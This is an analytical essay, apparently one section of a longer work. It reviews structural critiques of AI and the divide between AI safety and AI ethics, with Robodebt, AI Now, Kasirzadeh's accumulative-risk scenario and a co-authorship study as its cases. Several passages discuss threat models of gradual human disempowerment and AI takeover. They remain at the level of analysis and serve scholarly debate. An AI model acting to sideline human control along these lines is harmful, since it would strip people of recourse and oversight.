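The harvester did what its makers intended and nobody misused it, so the harm fits the definition of structural failure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave 39 years later. The harm also differs from the rationalists' usual examples, because the large growers came out ahead and so had no coordination failure to solve.

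Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a certain politics is the atomic bomb. Any government that keeps one, however democratic, needs a strict chain of command around it. He was more careful about railways and refineries. The historian Alfred Chandler had shown that they developed alongside large managerial hierarchies, but Winner asked whether the machinery required those hierarchies or whether somebody had imposed them for their own purposes. He noticed that people answer almost any appeal to liberty or equality at work with some version of "that's no way to run a railroad".

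The same question applies to Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't. If this follows from what AI is, only a decision not to build it would help, but if it follows from present rules on liability or ownership, different rules might be enough. Winner also thought that people have by far the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before they have invested money and formed habits around it, which is a reason to study such rules early.

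### Five ways to leave people out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) applied this tradition to machine learning. Selbst and colleagues were criticising their own field, in which computer scientists try to make algorithms fair. The paper describes five "traps" that result from abstraction, the habit programmers learn of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. Most of the examples are risk scores that help American judges decide whom to release before trial.

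The framing trap is the mistake of leaving out part of the system that decides the result. Suppose scoring software recommends detaining 30% of the defendants in each of two racial groups. A judge follows the recommendations for the first group, but in the second group also detains a tenth of the people the software recommended releasing. The second group's detention rate is then 37% (30 + 0.1 × 70), so the court has treated the groups unequally even though the software recommended the same rate for both.

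People fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting it doesn't suit. French engineers once designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may differ too much to use the same definition of fairness.

The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole meaning of a word such as "fairness". Journalists at ProPublica criticized the COMPAS score because its error rates differed between racial groups, and its maker replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Some definitions of fairness can't all be met at once, and mathematics can't determine which one matters more. Fairness in law also depends on procedure. Whether an employer broke the law by firing someone can depend on the reason, even though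 the person loses the job either way.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes people's behaviour. Judges who see a dangerousness score every day may come to care less about rehabilitation, for which they have no score. People also use new technology in existing disputes. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, the radiologists and technicians fought over who would manage the machines and interpret the results. Groups often then use the technology to strengthen positions they already held, which Selbst and colleagues call "reinforcement politics".

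The last is the solutionism trap, in which nobody considers that the best answer may involve no new technology. If defendants miss their court dates mainly because they are poor, paying their bus fares might do more good than improving the score.

The framing trap applies directly to alignment, although none of this is about superintelligence. An AI system that always does what its owner wants is in the same position as the risk score, because the result still depends on what the owner wants and what the owner's rivals do. Critch and Krueger made a similar complaint about alignment research in 2020. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) asked AI safety researchers to look out for the traps when they choose and define their problems. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which deals with the gap between what society needs and what technology can support, had a contributor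 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. So by 2021 these ideas had reached at least one place where safety researchers worked.

### The safety researchers' own list

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four other researchers set out five technical problems that they thought were ready for experiments. They wanted to prevent accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had one objective in mind and the system did something harmful and unexpected. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three of the five problems and looked for real cases that fitted them. (Their work seems to be older than its date, since its newest references are from 2020.)

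The first problem is safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without hurting anyone. Raji and Dobbe use the 2018 Uber crash as their example. Uber employed a test driver to take over if the car failed, but she was looking at her phone. Managers could catch such lapses by reviewing what drivers had been doing, but they rarely did. Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

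In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. AI safety researchers had worked on making sure that a person can always interrupt a system, and this driver could have taken control at any time. But investigators found that he relied too much on the automation and didn't understand its limits.

Raji and Dobbe's example of harmful side effects is a contest in which Netflix released viewing records to improve its recommendations. After a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy, Netflix cancelled its plans for another contest. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have cancelled otherwise. A company may knowingly sell a product that harms people because the harm falls on somebody else, but the term "side effect" suggests that the harm was unexpected.

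Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work is slow or expensive. One case Raji and Dobbe discuss is a tool based on IBM's Watson that was supposed to advise doctors at a cancer centre in Houston. The centre spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the tool from learning from patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead, and its advice was often too general to be useful. Raji and Dobbe add that it couldn't adapt when regulators approved a promising drug after tests on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They present this as one reason the project closed, but by their own dates the hospital had broken with IBM in 2017, a year before the drug's breakthrough.

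A few cases that researchers picked because they fit can't show how common such failures are, but they do show that the 2016 list missed important parts of some real accidents. Raji and Dobbe's account of the Uber crash stops at the company's safety culture. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who came from AI safety, had already given a more structural account in 2019, when they asked why Uber's engineers had disabled a brake and attributed this partly to competition. Dobbe later made the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

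### Robodebt

The Australian benefits scheme popularly known as Robodebt is a fuller case, because a royal commission later traced who had known what. The welfare agency began testing the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on it. The agency took annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly across the year, and compared the results with those reports.

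This arithmetic is wrong for anyone with irregular work. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income while she is on them. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, gets A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, and treats much of her benefit as an overpayment. Staff used to contact employers when figures didn't match. Under the new scheme, recipients had to prove the system wrong, often with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the agency recorded a debt.

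The agency was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as the checks it had previously made in a year. According to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$750 million of it. The checks that should have prevented this failed one after another:

1. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that the law did not allow debts calculated this way. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 left this out and said that no new law was necessary.
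2. The agency removed most of the human checking when it expanded the scheme in 2016, so no official had to look at a case and ask if the debt made sense.
3. From early 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt never heard of them.
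4. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated in 2017. His report asked for clearer letters and fairer treatment but did not challenge the scheme's legality. The royal commission found that officials had misled his office.
5. Legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government conceded in November that one woman's debt was unlawful, and stopped relying on averaging alone.

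The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that ministers and senior officials had kept the scheme going despite repeated warnings, and it linked the scheme to suicides.

Robodebt used no machine learning. It supports the structural critics because people lost their means of objecting even though the software did exactly what the government had asked. It is more mixed evidence for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human officials keep a state tied to human needs because they can use their judgment and refuse orders. The removal of the staff who used to check each case fits this argument, but the people who ignored the legal advice were human officials too, and they used their judgment to protect the scheme. More than three years passed after the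 expansion before it was stopped by people outside the agency, including victims who campaigned and lawyers who sued.

### Who owns the AI

The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group that once employed both Raji and Dobbe, examines the companies that make AI. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that people should ask whether the unaccountable power of OpenAI, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, instead of wasting time debating whether ChatGPT is useful. In 2023 a wave of new companies seemed likely to disrupt the market. By 2025 the leading companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

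AI Now's explanation begins around 2012, when researchers found that more data and computing power greatly improved AI. The largest technology companies had the most of both, and they hired the researchers who knew how to use them. Their laboratories then became prominent at the main academic conferences, so the field moved further towards research that only rich companies could afford. New AI companies rent cloud computing from the large companies, which gain whichever AI company wins. AI Now expects big companies to profit from the boom in data centres even if AI disappoints.

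AI Now says the companies also have a political strategy of presenting regulation as an obstacle to innovation and using the race with China to win public money and avoid scrutiny. It also says that powerful people use AI on people who lack power, for example in immigration enforcement, and that the people subjected to it often can't see the system, opt out or appeal.

This explains where the companies' advantages come from, which Critch mostly takes for granted in describing the production web. It is also a call to action for people who already want to fight what it calls "tech oligarchy", and it gives little space to the companies' side. A LessWrong moderator would probably have kept it off the frontpage for trying to persuade, but the same economic history in a calmer tone would have met the written rules.

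### What was old and what was new

The structural critics were ahead on the problem of dependence on a few companies. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate about AI and the economy often concerns power passing to a small group of people, and they then consider the possibility that it passes to the AI systems themselves. They mention only in an appendix that firms with large investments in advanced AI own most of the biggest social media sites. AI Now explains much more about which companies matter and how they got into that position.

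Loss of recourse was an old theme as well. AI Now describes people who can't contest a machine's decision, and Robodebt shows how that can happen with very simple software. Kulveit and colleagues go further. They worry that AI could write laws too complicated for people to understand. They also consider the last resort when courts and elections have failed, which Australians didn't need because their courts still worked. A government has always had to fear that its soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated police and armies would remove that fear.

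Regulatory capture needed the least new work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes, an example that would fit easily into AI Now's report. They also warn that relying on the state for protection, for example through an income paid out of taxes on AI, can backfire. This warning is a real addition, because AI Now wants governments to take on the companies and worries about the state mainly when companies or their allies control it.

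Critics had also written about machines replacing workers, but usually particular groups of workers and particular machines. McCormick's moulders had power because he needed them, and lost it when he found a substitute. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to everyone at once, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A moulder who lost his job in Chicago could still vote and look for work at another factory. If AI replaces people in nearly all these roles, they can't find work elsewhere, and governments have less reason to listen to their votes.

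Parts of that step also had precedents. Economists had studied what happens to wages when machines can do nearly any job, and political scientists had studied states that don't depend on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this and say their argument generalises earlier work on single systems. Their main contribution was to combine the parts and ask whether losing influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.

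### Whom the disempowerment paper cites

The January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment* lists 70 references. Political science is well represented, with works by Charles Tilly on how European states came to depend on their people, Margaret Levi on why citizens pay taxes, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani on oil states, and Michael Lipsky on the discretion of officials who deal with the public. The paper also cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose 2018 chapter on AI and inequality is important to its argument about wages.

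About five of the 70 come from AI ethics or from legal scholars close to it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Mireille Hildebrandt and Sue Anne Teo on the danger that automated law becomes alien to the people who live under it, and they cite a review of the ethics of using AI in hiring. They also discuss a 2021 paper with "superintelligence" in its title, which Dominic Leggett presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The paper describes corporations as machines with a single purpose and many of the legal rights of humans, which is close to the comparison that Chiang made and Yudkowsky rejected.

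The list omits Winner, Selbst and colleagues, Raji and Dobbe, and AI Now. It also omits Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote about companies that profit from watching people, and Kate Crawford, who wrote about the labour and minerals that go into AI. The most surprising absence is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has argued for years that new technology benefits ordinary people only when they have enough power to insist on it.

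These omissions prove little by themselves. *Artificial Power* came out too late for the January version, and Kulveit and colleagues did cite a 2015 article by Dafoe on technological determinism, which appeared in a leading journal of science and technology studies and deals with the same dispute as Winner's essay. One reference list also can't represent a whole community. But this one is some evidence against the idea that AI safety researchers avoided all social science, because it includes many political scientists and far fewer critics of technology. A general lack of training would not explain that difference, but the subject might, since an argument about states naturally leads to people who study states.

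### Risks that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), a work from AI ethics, directly connects the two fields. It distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system suddenly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. AI ethics researchers already study these smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

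She describes how it could happen in a scenario set in 2040:

1. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income.
2. Fake images and personalised propaganda make it almost impossible to hold a sensible public debate. Governments watch their citizens closely, so people censor themselves and stop trusting the authorities.
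3. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets that were already unstable collapse, and riots follow.
4. Because people no longer trust their governments or each other, countries can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

She draws on systems analysis, which engineers and ecologists use to study how a local failure spreads through a network. A fault at one power station can overload its neighbours, and a lake or a climate can change abruptly once it passes a threshold. On this view, it makes little sense for separate groups to work on social harms and existential risk, since social harms may cause existential risk. She proposes central control of the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, and many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share their findings, rather like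 financial regulators.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread. The pandemic shows that a crisis can reach everywhere, but people recovered from it, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations, thereby conceding that nobody has tested the model yet.

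Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh among their forerunners, but their argument has different policy implications. In her scenario, catastrophe happens because institutions become fragile and break. In theirs, institutions may work better than ever, with economic growth, less crime and more efficient public services, but stop depending on people. Making power grids and markets more resilient would help against her scenario but might do nothing against theirs, and could make it worse if it involved replacing unreliable human staff with AI.

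Her argument also shows that someone distant from the rationalists could take extinction seriously. It appeared a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it uses the social harms that AI ethics researchers had catalogued and the definition of existential risk that Oxford philosophers had developed.

### What the older work could not supply

AI safety researchers would have learned little about very capable AI from the structural critics, even by reading them closely. *Artificial Power* treats artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as a myth that serves the companies' interests. It describes AI's tendency to make things up as an intractable problem, says that AI often fails at basic tasks, and claims that no profitable use was in sight in 2025. The doubts about ability now look much weaker, because by late 2026 AI agents could often finish software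 jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. That progress doesn't settle whether investors have paid too much for the companies.

Much of AI Now's case holds despite this mistake, because AI Now argues that the companies' power is harmful whether or not the technology works. A useless system can still cut off somebody's benefits. The argument about human labour does depend on the technology working, because a government will need its people until AI can do their work well. Somebody who expects AI to keep failing has no reason to ask what happens once it can.

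The critics' reliance on real cases was also a limitation. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to test their ideas of what could go wrong against such cases, and they warn that speculative models can misrepresent how engineers and companies behave. This is good advice for self-driving cars and benefits systems. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens when institutions stop needing people, which they point out nobody has ever seen.

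## Mistrust between AI safety and AI ethics, and how far apart they are

Kulveit and colleagues cited many political scientists and few critics of technology. Mistrust of AI ethics could produce that pattern without anyone organising a boycott. The framing trap, for example, is the mistake of judging a piece of software apart from the people who act on its results. An alignment researcher can use this idea only if he comes across it, thinks the people who had it are competent, and recognises it as a kind of argument he accepts. If he doesn't then cite it, the next researcher may never come across it. Mistrust could therefore have effects long after people stopped feeling it, because a student who joins AI safety today with no grudge will still mostly read what her seniors cited.

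### Separate venues

AI ethics researchers publish much of their work at two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). AI safety had no conference of its own in 2021, when *AI Development for the Public Interest* described it as a young field that met in workshops at the large machine-learning conferences. Many safety researchers skip conferences altogether. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the field trains, funds and publishes its own people, and some of them post their findings on LessWrong first. A large part of the reason is speed, since someone who expects human-level AI within two years doesn't want to spend months on peer review.

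Critch's co-author David Krueger has asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual venues. He reported in 2023 that they say everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are busy. None of these answers concerns AI ethics. Transformer also reports that researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) keep reinventing existing methods. That complaint is about technical methods, not politics or extinction. If AI safety researchers overlook other computer scientists too, then a habit of publishing among friends explains part of their distance from AI ethics, and mistrust explains less of it.

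Academics also kept their distance from AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone who wants to convert them to a religion.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Four practices sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who is interested in the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. She could do all of this without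 reading any papers from FAccT.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, reports that Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everybody ends up thinking alike. A community like that would be slow to pick up ideas from outside. But plenty of academic fields run on trust and reputation, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their analysis, so they can't say whether that field is any more open.

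When somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to get through and could not see its main point, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and a third comment was about how to format abstracts. Nobody discussed whether the paper described their community accurately. One neglected post is weak evidence. Rationalist readers also had some reason to expect an attack, because the paper came out in the same journal issue as an article by Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL, and Tech Policy Press interviewed Ahmed and Torres together.

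### What each side holds against the other

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. TechCrunch reported that AI ethicists thought it ignored "the actual harms", even though the pause would have slowed companies they had been criticising for years.

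*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) sets out the grievances that AI safety and AI ethics hold against each other. The essay warns that it is describing stereotypes, which it then tries to dispel. It also omits some references to protect individuals, so readers can't trace every accusation to the person who made it.

People in AI ethics complain that safety researchers have called their concerns dumb or treated them as bids for status. Some of them lost their jobs for raising such concerns, often at companies that now spend heavily on alignment. They believe that AI safety has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions, and that it now dominates discussion of AI in government. They also think the science is sloppy, because people who warn about AI don't explain how it would kill anyone and rely on a bad analogy with nuclear weapons.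 And they find the focus on extinction somewhat elitist, because extinction is about the only harm from AI that rich people would be as likely to suffer as anyone else.

AI safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. If the danger is real, working only on bias might be futile. They object to being met with insults instead of reasons, such as "fearmongering", "fetish" and comparisons with religion. They also object to the description of language models as "spicy autocorrect", which looks less accurate now than it once did. Some say that colleagues mocked them for raising the subject and that they could have lost jobs over it. They particularly resent the claim that their concerns are fundamentally racist or eugenicist.

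The essay traces most of this to one real disagreement. People in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually produce AI that nobody can control, and people in AI ethics think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their views on urgency, money and each other's good faith largely follow from that. The two groups also argue differently. According to the essay, alignment researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk. Such questions are normal on LessWrong, but their hosts felt interrogated and came to trust them less.

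Hardly any of these grievances concern the structural work itself. According to the same essay, both sides want to address competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both believe that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. If mistrust kept AI safety researchers from reading about corporate power, the two sides already agreed on much of that subject.

The essay cites an EA Forum post by Steven Byrnes whose title calls "X distracts from Y" a "thinly-disguised fight over group status / politics". That may be true of some of the complaints. The two rationalist habits could also reinforce each other here, since people who believe that politics ruins reasoning have an excuse to stop listening once they classify a complaint as political.

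### The TESCREAL label and the question of who started it

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the distant future matter a great deal morally. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have common roots, including eugenics. People in AI safety answer that the label lumps together quite distinct ideas.

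*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) is by someone who has worked in both fields but says his heart is in safety. Häggström reports Torres's argument that people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up belong to the same family, and that the first group will join the race as soon as they think alignment is solved. He finds some support for this in the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept racing. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of deception for leaving out the last 14 words of a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had said that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but in the omitted words he said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

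Häggström concluded that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected both sides to make them equally. The safety researchers he talks to almost never object to ethicists' work, only to the demand that they stop their own. From the safety side, he found little more than Hinton's comparison and an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky.

He is probably right about who asks whom to be quiet, but that is only one form of hostility. People who feel they are winning the contest for attention have no reason to ask for silence. They can ignore the other side's work, which would do more than any insult to keep structural ideas out of AI safety. Hostility from AI ethics could have the same effect, since few people study the work of someone who has called them a eugenicist. Who behaved worse therefore matters for assigning blame, but less for explaining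 why ideas did not spread between the two fields.

Häggström also suggests that ethicists may dismiss the risk of extinction out of habit and an attachment to identity politics, though he admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. Alexander objected when Chiang explained technology executives' fears by their psychology, and the same objection applies here.

### Four ways of handling the quarrel

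*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways researchers deal with these tensions. One is "radical confrontation", in which people try to discredit the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this can be useful when it rests on careful study, because it exposes hidden assumptions and shows whose evidence counts. In hasty blog posts and on social media, it mostly hardens opinions and drives away undecided newcomers. Using TESCREAL as an accusation seems to be an example of radical confrontation, as does dismissing ethics work as insufficiently technical.

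"Disengagement" means declining to discuss the disagreement, often because people would rather do technical work. Christiano's decision to keep arguments about who should have power separate from alignment research partly fits this description. Disengagement avoids conflict, but it also lets caricatures persist because nobody checks whether they are accurate.

"Compartmentalised coexistence" is more polite. The two sides share a conference or a committee, state their priorities, and divide the work, with one taking fairness and the other alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that neither side then takes responsibility for problems on the border between them, and that each may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them.

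They prefer "critical bridging", in which researchers identify exactly where they disagree and still cooperate on particular problems. They suggest structured debates, jointly designed tests of AI systems, and joint definitions of where the risks interact, as in Kasirzadeh's own argument that ordinary social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. They concede that confrontation may sometimes be better, since a company can use compromise as an excuse to do nothing.

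Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not measure how common each of these is. Confrontation gets the publicity, but a polite division of labour would explain the neglect of structural failure at least as well. Gradual disempowerment is a danger on the scale of extinction that comes about through changes in jobs, law and ownership. If one field studies extinction and the other studies jobs and law, each can reasonably assume that gradual disempowerment is the other's subject.

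### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument turns the complaint about resources into a factual claim that warnings about extinction draw limited attention away from harm AI is already doing. The editors of *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". The editorial is quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs risks.

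*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction produced hype and investment, which then distracted people from present harms. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the hype drew effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think it is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that faster development then made people more afraid. They take the worry about technology executives more seriously, because executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from current harms.

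More attention to AI safety does not have to mean less for AI ethics. Häggström points out that it would if the two fields shared a fixed pool of attention and money, but alarm about AI might also enlarge the pool. He cites Erich Grunewald, who looked at various indicators and found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew over the rest of 2023 after that spring's open letters. They might have grown anyway, since there was so much interest in AI that year.

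Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have.

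The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who had read them rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. In the last study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

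One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, headlines about existential risk lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The third and largest study found no such drop. These results suggest that a few frightening headlines do not make the public care much less about bias or job losses, and may not make it care less at all.

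That leaves the institutional version of the argument. People in AI ethics complain mainly about regulators, academics and funders, none of which Hoes and Gilardi tested. A participant in their study can give ten points to both kinds of danger, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms. Hoes qualified her claim in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

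On social media she was less careful and contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". In the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the writer accepted the result, which was good news for AI safety, but called her phrase "beyond obnoxious".

None of this shows whether fear of a sudden AI takeover led safety researchers themselves to neglect slower dangers. Hoes and Gilardi sorted risks into existential and immediate. Gradual disempowerment fits neither category well, because it would start with something like job losses and end in catastrophe.

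### How often the two sides write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide by counting who writes papers with whom. They worked like this:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing in general, and three were on ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI.
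2. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then read the title and abstract of each and judged whether the paper was really about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They called a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords (2,874 papers), "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords (2,959), and "mixed" if it matched both (609).
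4. They labelled authors in the same way, from all their papers together. For the network of authors they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people, and linked any two who had written together.

The language model was necessary because the keywords alone let in too many irrelevant papers. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The model did much better, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions each agreed with more than 90% of them.

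Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six links joined two people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. They also measured how many steps separate one researcher from another, where each step goes from an author to a co-author. They could connect only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side within five steps, compared with the 21.5% they would have expected if the labels had been random. They conclude that the schism is "a structural reality".

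The keyword labels, however, suggest that about half of the study's 4,564 repeat authors have worked on both safety and ethics. Of all the repeat authors, 27% were labelled pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

The 83.1% seems to depend on assigning these mixed authors to one side or the other. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. A calculation using pure authors alone would therefore have given 100% homophily. The published percentages fit a calculation that assigns every author to a side, with 46.9% of links between safety authors, 36.2% between ethics authors and 16.9% across. (For safety, 46.9 ÷ (46.9 + 16.9) gives 73.5%, and for ethics, 36.2 ÷ (36.2 + 16.9) gives 68.2%. This 16.9% is unrelated to the identical share of pairs connected within five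 steps.) Someone with three safety papers and two ethics papers presumably counted as a safety researcher.

Another problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write a paper on how to make a chatbot ignore its safety training, the paper links them and also moves both their labels towards safety. Roytburg and Miller tested the result by shuffling the labels at random, which breaks that connection. The real network was therefore almost bound to look more divided than the shuffled ones. With two sides of roughly this size, random links would join people on the same side about 51% of the time. It is hard to know how much of the gap between that and the observed 83% reflects a real preference rather than the method.

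Roytburg and Miller also call the contact between the fields fragile, because most of it runs through a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But people with many co-authors are in the middle of any such network, and the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, so the divide adds only about five points. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top group's share fell to zero, which they took as a sign of fragility. However, 1% of the 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 removes the whole group, and its share also fell to zero in the shuffled networks.

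In an appendix, Roytburg and Miller give figures for pairs within each field, which make the comparison with 21.5% look less dramatic. The table shows the share of pairs they could connect.

| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected within five steps than two ethics researchers are. On average, 19.3% of same-field pairs are connected within five steps, and the rate for cross-field pairs is only 2.4 points lower. The same-field average is itself below the 21.5% that random labels predict, probably because shuffling labels some mixed authors, who have more connections, as belonging to a single field. At seven steps, the gap between same-field and cross-field pairs is smaller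 and no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links papers that share an author, and the fields look closer in it. Homophily falls to 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper connect it to another safety paper.

The keyword lists make structural failure harder to study because they split the subject between safety and ethics. "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom" are safety keywords, while "economic displacement", "job automation" and "power asymmetry" are ethics keywords. An alignment researcher who wrote about AI making people economically useless could therefore count as an ethics author. The data lack the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because they do not include the 2025 proceedings in which it appeared. Safety keywords also include "testing" and "validation", so many of the safety authors may be machine-learning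 researchers who have never looked at LessWrong.

Joint papers are also a poor test of whether researchers in one field learn from the other. Roytburg and Miller chose them over citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, which is reasonable for a study of collaboration. But a safety researcher could learn a great deal from Winner without writing a paper with him. The study also doesn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, so we can't tell whether 83% is unusually high.

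Their best evidence of a lasting division may be the call for papers for the conference where they presented the study. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held the conference, exists to bring the two fields together, but they noticed that the call still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

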